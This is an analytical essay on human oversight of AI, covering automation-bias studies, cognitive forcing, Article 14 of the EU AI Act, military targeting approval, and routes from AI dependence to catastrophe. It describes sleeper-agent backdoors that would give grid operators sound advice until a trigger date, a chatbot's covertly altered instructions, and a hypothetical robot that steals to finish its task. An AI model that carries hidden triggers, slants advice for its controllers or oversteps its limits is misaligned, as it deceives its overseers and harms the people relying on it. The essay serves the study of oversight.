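### Delay and blame

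A reviewer who holds up a good proposal may have to explain the delay the same day. If she approves a bad one, the harm may appear months later, or nobody may ever trace it to her. An employer who counts cases closed per hour therefore teaches her to approve, even if she was trained to be sceptical.

When a serious failure comes to light, the blame often falls on the person overseeing the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the crash of Flight 447 as an example in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator in the driver's seat pleaded guilty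 to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but Uber had made the design and staffing decisions that left her as the only safeguard.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that most people cannot do the oversight they require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should have rejected. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that people can supervise it in the way proposed, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. Some useful systems would wait months for a study, but that would be better than discovering after 10,000 decisions that the reviewers had caught almost no errors.

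### What happens when people check AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, an arrangement roughly like the one most oversight rules require.

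The average combines very different results across tasks. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (by 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (by 0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, the AI scored 73 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI also scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

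AI has improved a lot since 2023, so more tasks may now resemble the hotel reviews. That does not mean people should stop checking all of them, because these experiments mostly measured average performance. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 40 valid targets and stops one strike on a hospital has lowered the system's accuracy, but most people would still want her there. The result does undermine the common assumption that adding a person can only make a decision safer. Two popular fixes, explanations and confidence scores, also made no significant difference to performance.

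Few of these experiments tested experts under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Both times, half of the images had a time limit of 10 seconds each.

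| Measure | No time limit | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers that experts changed to wrong ones, following wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. By this measure, automation bias affected about 7 per cent of the estimates made with AI, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent found in earlier research in other medical specialities. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent.

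The finding about larger mistakes is fairly weak by itself. Each column has only 19 cases, and they varied so widely that a gap of 8.4 points could easily be chance. The finding is more believable because the experts also moved their estimates further towards the AI's under the time limit, and that difference was statistically significant. The 7 per cent is uncertain too, because no group repeated the task without AI. Some experts may have changed their minds only because they were seeing a difficult image for the second time.

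The AI reduced the average error in both conditions, and helped more when time was short. But when experts followed the AI across the 25 per cent line, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. A hospital that looked only at the average error would miss this, even though which side of the line an estimate falls on can determine whether a patient's test result is reliable.

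### Making people think first

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make a person stop and think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

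When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48 per cent in the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent, but people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the forcing designs did not significantly reduce how often people followed the AI's wrong advice.

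Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done about 5 percentage points worse when it was right. Forcing therefore suits decisions where accepting a bad proposal does more harm than rejecting a good one. Participants also found these designs more complex. Those who most enjoyed hard thinking gained the most from them.

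Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, but *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about what the plan assumed reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort, though participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been no better than asking neither.

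An office that chooses its safeguards by asking staff what they like might therefore choose the wrong ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends a lighter option, an extra click or disclaimer at critical points. This takes almost no effort, but someone who clicks through a disclaimer 500 times a day will probably stop reading it.

### What each remedy costs

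| Remedy | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Some good actions that the limits block | A case arises that nobody foresaw |
| Compulsory delay | Speed | Harm arrives before the delay ends |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Much of the labour the software would have saved | The reviewer knows too little or has too many cases |
| Independent data | A second sensor, source or team | Both sources share the same mistake |
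| Planted test errors | Time spent on false cases | Reviewers learn to recognise them, or one escapes into real use |
| Rate limits | Good proposals that nobody acts on | An enemy or an emergency sets the pace |
| Reversible steps | Slower or smaller actions | The harm is immediate and permanent |
| Later audit | Staff time and honest records | The first error is already a disaster |

A rate limit is the most direct way to deal with high volume. If the invented office goes back from 10,000 proposals to 1,000, it approves 10 wrong proposals instead of 350. It also gives up 8,550 correct proposals, or about 25 for every error it avoids. That is a poor trade-off for parking fines or spam filters, but it may be a very good one for air strikes, especially when the commander can strike the remaining targets the following week.

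Reviewers can also save time by checking only the most doubtful proposals. Suppose the office's software picks out the 1,000 most doubtful of its 10,000 proposals, and these contain 400 of the 500 errors. Reviewers who concentrate on them and catch 80 per cent stop 320 errors, so 180 get through, about half as many as when the same staff skimmed all 10,000. If the 1,000 contain only 250 of the errors, 300 get through, an improvement that hardly justifies the effort. The method is weakest against errors that look normal, such as an old database entry that lists a school as a naval building. It would also break a rule that a person must approve every proposal, even where it lets fewer errors through.

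Vaccaro and colleagues similarly recommend giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better than people. Only three of the experiments they collected tested this with a fixed division of work. Those experiments had better results than the usual arrangement, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

Airports have long planted fake threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts images of guns or bombs into the X-rays of real bags, then displays a message revealing the test. Screeners see threats more often as a result, and the airport can measure how many they catch. An army could do the same with false targets, but it would need a very reliable way to remove them before anyone fired.

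Audits and reversible steps work together. If auditors properly re-examined 200 randomly chosen approvals from the office that passed 350 errors, they would find about seven bad ones on average, enough to reveal a problem. If the approvals were for bank payments with a one-day hold, the bank could still stop many of the remaining bad ones. For decisions like these, acting quickly and keeping the power to undo is probably better than a rushed approval. When nobody can undo the action, safeguards have to work beforehand, mainly through strict limits, independent data and fewer proposals. A compulsory pause can also help if the situation can wait, though it has to last longer than the five-second trading halt of the Flash Crash.

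### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

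When a system identifies someone from a distance by face or another physical feature, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. If each checker misses 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent of them. But if they look at the same blurred photograph, they will often make the same mistake, and the figure could be close to 20 per cent.

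Article 14 is better than only requiring a human in the loop, because it covers the reviewer's understanding and authority as well as the final approval, and it scales oversight to the risk. But it sets no minimum time per decision, no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. Knowing about automation bias doesn't give a reviewer a second source of information. Green's criticism therefore still applies, unless regulators ask companies for evidence that their reviewers find mistakes.

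The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its human oversight requirement, Article 14, would not apply to Maven even if a European army bought it.

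### What an approval button proves

American officials usually answer concerns about military AI by pointing to the person who approves the strike. In May 2026, Vice President J.D. Vance told graduating Air Force cadets that military personnel must keep the final decision on targeting, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.

At a congressional hearing on AI and human rights on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentioned concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative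 Governance discussed the approval button, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA discussed whether anyone had exercised judgement. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed failures and later audits.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Vance described who has the authority to decide, while the witnesses asked whether that person uses it. An officer can have full authority over a strike and still know nothing about the target except what the software shows her.

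A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that they were concerned the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe of AI Errors in Military Operations*). The Pentagon also wants to change its rules, though partly for other reasons. Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May that its framework for autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", citing enemy capabilities and lessons from Iran (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

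An opinion article in War on the Rocks argues that Western armies cannot keep their current form of oversight and also select targets at machine speed. It proposes that governments agree now on which judgements must stay human, and that a second AI act as a "red team", constantly looking for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each proposed strike. This could help a hurried officer, because an objection gives her a reason to stop. But different models often make the same mistakes, so the second AI would need sources the first had not used. The article also warns that questioning the machine can use up the time the machine saved.

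Neither an officer's approval log nor a nurse's acceptance rate can show whether that person exercised judgement. The log would be more useful if it recorded how long the officer had each file open, which outside sources she consulted and what she rejected. Planting errors in the files would give the most direct evidence. An officer who caught 16 of 20 would probably catch between 56 and 94 per cent of similar errors, but if she caught only two, her review would add little.

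## Routes from dependence to catastrophe

A catastrophe in the strict sense leaves nobody able to put things right. When an officer approves a strike on the wrong building, people may die, but the army can still find the mistake and change its procedures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that are catastrophic in the strict sense: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. The paper also points out that evidence for one step towards these outcomes is not evidence for the next. For example, evidence that a war could kill millions doesn't show that the survivors would be unable to rebuild. Similarly, handing decisions to AI is not permanent as long as people can take them back.

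The table shows four routes, each read from left to right. "Observed" steps have happened, in some cases only with ordinary software. "Plausible" steps need no major invention but have not happened on the scale that matters. "Speculative" steps depend on a breakdown or a technology that nobody has seen.

| Route | Observed | Plausible | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals remove approval to gain speed | Some air defences fire without approval | Rivals remove approval from more weapons, and their machines start a short clash | Leaders cannot stop the clash, and it becomes a nuclear war |
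| A common adviser fails everywhere | One bad software update disables many institutions at once | A fault or hidden tampering in a shared AI misleads them all | Power, food and payments fail for so long that society cannot recover |
| Whoever controls the advisers gains control over institutions | A company changes its chatbot's answers for all users | The company or a government secretly steers officials' decisions | Nobody can remove those in control |
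| People keep authority but cannot decide | People hand tasks and personal choices to AI | Institutions stop training people who could manage without it | Institutions no longer need people, and the loss becomes permanent |

### Rivals that remove approval

Suppose two states are each deciding whether a person must approve what their weapons do. Each state starts with 10 points (all numbers here are invented). If only one drops this requirement, it gains 4 points from being faster and its rival loses 4. Both states also lose 3 points each time either one drops the requirement, because an accidental war becomes more likely.

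| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 11 |
| A removes approval | A 11, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A does better by removing approval whatever B does. It gets 11 points instead of 10 if B keeps approval, and 4 instead of 3 if B removes it. B faces the same choice, so both remove approval and get 4 points each, although both would have preferred the 10 they would get if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither government is reckless or wrong about the danger.

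A smaller speed advantage reverses the result. If being faster is worth only 2 points, a state whose rival keeps approval gets 10 by keeping it too and 9 by removing it. If the rival has removed approval, the state gets 5 by keeping it and 4 by removing it. Both states therefore keep approval whatever the other does. A state can shrink its rival's speed advantage by making its own forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, or by training its officers to approve urgent actions faster.

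Verification can also help. Suppose the speed advantage is still 4 points, but inspectors may catch a state that cheats before it gains anything. The other state then removes approval too, and both get 4. If the chance of being caught is p, a state that cheats can expect 4p + 11(1 − p) points, which is less than 10 once p is above one in seven. If speed is worth 6 points, p has to be above one in three, so a larger speed advantage requires better inspection. Checking that states have kept approval would be as hard as verifying a ban on autonomous weapons. If both states have already removed approval, neither gains by restoring it alone.

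Companies face a similar dilemma, but a government can change their payoffs. In the table, a fine of 2 points for removing approval would be enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that companies in meatpacking, mining and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. States have no regulator above them, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

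The best case for removing human approval comes from cyber defence. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and its exploitation by attackers. By its count, the average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026, and it could reach a minute by 2028. AI tools can now both find a flaw and write the repair, but the repair then waits for a person to review it. If attackers need one hour and the reviewer needs three, the network is exposed for two hours. The average covers only flaws that were exploited, so it overstates the danger of a typical flaw, but defenders can't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

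This is a strong argument for letting software repair a state's own computers, but a much weaker one for letting it strike back. A rival loses nothing when its neighbour fixes a flaw sooner, so faster repair creates no dilemma, and engineers can usually undo a bad repair. But attackers often work through other people's computers, so an automatic counterattack might disable a hospital in a third country, whose government would see an unprovoked attack. The Cipher Brief article itself treats lethal force as a harder case.

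A clash between machines would still have to grow into a war that leaders could not stop, and no flash war has happened, even on a small scale. This route would be more worrying if a major power let its software retaliate abroad without approval, and less worrying if rivals let each other inspect their weapons' approval records.

### One adviser that fails everywhere

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. No AI adviser was involved, but the update reached customers automatically to protect them quickly, which is also the reason for letting AI install repairs without review.

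When many organisations share a system, their failures happen at the same time, even if the total number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 power companies each use an adviser that fails one day in 1,000. If the advisers are separate, one of the companies has a failure about every ten days, and its neighbours can usually help. If all the companies share one adviser, they all fail on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days, or just under three years.

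Corrupted advice would be harder to notice than a crash. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list attacks that researchers have demonstrated in experiments, including poisoned training data and "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Standard safety measures do not always remove the hidden behaviour. An attacker could tamper with an AI that advises grid operators so that it gave sound advice until a certain date and dangerous advice afterwards. Tests before that date might find nothing wrong.

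Competing advisers are a good defence against this. If the 100 companies used five unrelated providers, an attacker would have to corrupt all five to mislead everyone. Competition protects less well against accidental errors, because different models often make the same ones. It fails if the providers all build on the same model.

Even a failure across several countries probably wouldn't cause permanent collapse. Weeks without electricity could kill a great many people, but survivors in less affected places would still have tools, books and farmland. The danger is greater if nobody remembers how to run the grid without the adviser. A power company could test whether its staff still know how by switching the adviser off for a week in a planned exercise. If the company thought the test was too risky to run, it would already have a serious problem.

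### Control over the advisers

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Governments can also shape chatbots' answers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with China's rules on AI content.

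Users quickly noticed what was wrong with Grok. A subtler change could do more damage, especially if legislators relied on the chatbot. Suppose a bill is about to fail by 240 votes to 260, and all 500 legislators use the same AI to summarise it. If a slanted summary changes the minds of one in 20 opponents, 13 of them switch and the bill passes by 253 to 247. Each of the 13 could give a sensible reason for switching. As far as anyone knows, this has not happened, but Sharma and colleagues cite signs that British members of parliament already use AI to help write speeches.

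Voters, courts or, in the last resort, soldiers could still remove from power anyone who won votes this way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) stresses that governments depend on security forces whose members can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. If machines did the work of such units, a coup might need only the few people who controlled the machines. Engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but someone would have to decide which orders were unlawful.

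Some measures against other dangers would make this one worse. Letting only a few approved companies offer powerful AI might keep it away from terrorists, but it would leave everyone with a smaller choice of advisers. Kapoor and Narayanan warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that licensing could give governments continuing authority over which models companies may release. They would rather spend money on defences, such as finding flaws in the computers of hospitals and power grids.

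If a provider were proved to have secretly slanted its advice on a law that affected its profits, that would be a serious warning. It would be reassuring if outside auditors could read the instructions that providers give their models, and if a ministry could change providers within days without losing its records.

### Authority without the ability to decide

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup, a crash or a hostile machine. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less obviously, because institutions need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies depend on people as workers and customers. A state that needs taxes and skilled workers has a reason to build schools even if its rulers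 don't care about children.

Governments would have less reason to attend to their citizens if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to write the laws and explain them. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but have little say. In the extreme version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live.

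Competition pushes institutions in this direction much as it pushes the two states in the payoff table. A company that checks its AI carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies also have less reason to train people for work they expect AI to take over. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that cutting junior jobs threatens the supply of future experts. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves money at once, but in ten years it may have no lawyers who can tell whether the AI's contracts are sound.

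Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

Evidence exists for only the early steps. Sharma and colleagues describe Claude users who called the chatbot "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. They also suggest that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but the people in them mostly accept what the AI proposes, important work could gradually stop matching what anyone wants. A few extreme conversations don't establish that this is happening to companies or governments.

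The most detailed criticism, a set of rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. Most people might lose their influence, but a few would become enormously powerful. It also argues that the leaders of a handful of states and companies are unlikely to compete until they all lose control, because they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and honest AI advisers could warn them of the danger. It estimates that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

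Ownership may protect people less than this criticism suggests. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the criticism is right that somebody would probably gain from the process. If the danger is a few owners with too much power, governments could use taxes and competition law to reduce it, even if nobody solves how to make AI share human goals.

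Jedlička objects that the theory treats people as onlookers, because it includes the forces that speed the process up but leaves out those that slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Countries also differ, so the European Union may restrict AI that the United States allows. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose control at the same time. It is a weaker reason to doubt that any one country would, since the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and Jedlička expects resistance to cause serious conflicts.

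*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will, but a parliament that can repeal a tax law written by AI also needs someone who can write a better one. Others question whether losing control would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that an AI that truly served people could decide better than they do, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett compares a peaceful loss of human power to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people regret. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants could still work and vote, which weakens the comparison. Handing over decisions is also much safer if people can take them back when the AI is wrong.

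Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the process, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A more direct test would be to ask a finance ministry to prepare an ordinary budget without its AI. If the staff could do it, even slowly, they would still have a real choice about whether to follow the AI's advice. If they couldn't, the minister signing the budget would have little choice but to accept what the AI produced.

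### What implants would add

An implant could make any adviser harder to escape, but much of what people fear would need devices that do not exist.

| Possible effect | What devices can do now | What no device can do |
|---|---|---|
| Constant access | Carry an AI's voice through an earpiece or a cochlear implant | Deliver advice as a thought |
| Difficulty of refusal | Leave some Parkinson's patients with severe symptoms when switched off | Make healthy people depend on an implant to think or work normally |
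| Less chance to inspect an input | Change the current before the patient can judge whether to accept it | Plant a recommendation, or reliably steer a complex choice such as which job to take |

Constant access therefore adds little to the danger, because a phone already provides it. The danger would increase most if people could no longer inspect an input to their decisions. A minister can reread a slanted summary or show it to a colleague, but she could do neither with a slight feeling that one option was better.

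The number of operations needed also limits the danger. Giving implants to 1 per cent of a country of 60 million people would take 600,000 operations, about three times as many people as Medtronic has treated with deep brain stimulation. A few implants could still matter if the people who had them commanded armies. There would be more to fear if a blinded experiment showed that stimulation changed healthy people's important choices without their noticing, and less if repeated attempts to show this failed.

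### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving, but they doubt that people will hand it power quickly. Companies have to turn a model into a product, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators, which can take decades. A system also has to prove itself in small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them because that was quicker, its owner would switch it off well before it could be put in charge of a factory. They agree that if a person must approve every action, that person will approve them without checking or the company will lose to a less careful rival, but they expect audits, automatic stops and limited permissions to keep people in control.

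The Maven targeting software took years to spread through the US military, which partly supports the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that claim, and personal advice is a good counterexample. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT when it was less than three years old. A minister can ask a chatbot for advice without waiting the years that the ministry may need to approve an official system.

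Personal advisers may also be harder to regulate than machines. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because the harm was hard to trace and regulators were slow to act. If someone takes the wrong job on an assistant's advice, that harm is also harder to trace than the cause of a crash. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, but adds that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

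Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers are some evidence against this prediction, but they don't refute it, because giving away part of a £1 bonus barely goes against a person's interests.

Slow adoption guards against some routes better than others. It gives engineers time to find faults in a shared adviser before every power company uses it. It helps less against the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is gradual anyway, though it gives people longer to notice and resist. It also doesn't determine what armies will do in a war, when a government may accept risks that no company could.

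Keeping AI out of decisions also has victims. Road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, mostly because of ordinary human mistakes. If driverless cars prevented a tenth of those deaths, they would save 119,000 lives a year. Counting only people alive today, that would equal the expected deaths from an added risk of human extinction of about one in 70,000 a year. Nobody can measure a risk that small, so we can't use this comparison to decide how much AI to allow. But a country can decide on each use separately, for example by allowing driverless taxis while still requiring a person to approve a missile launch.
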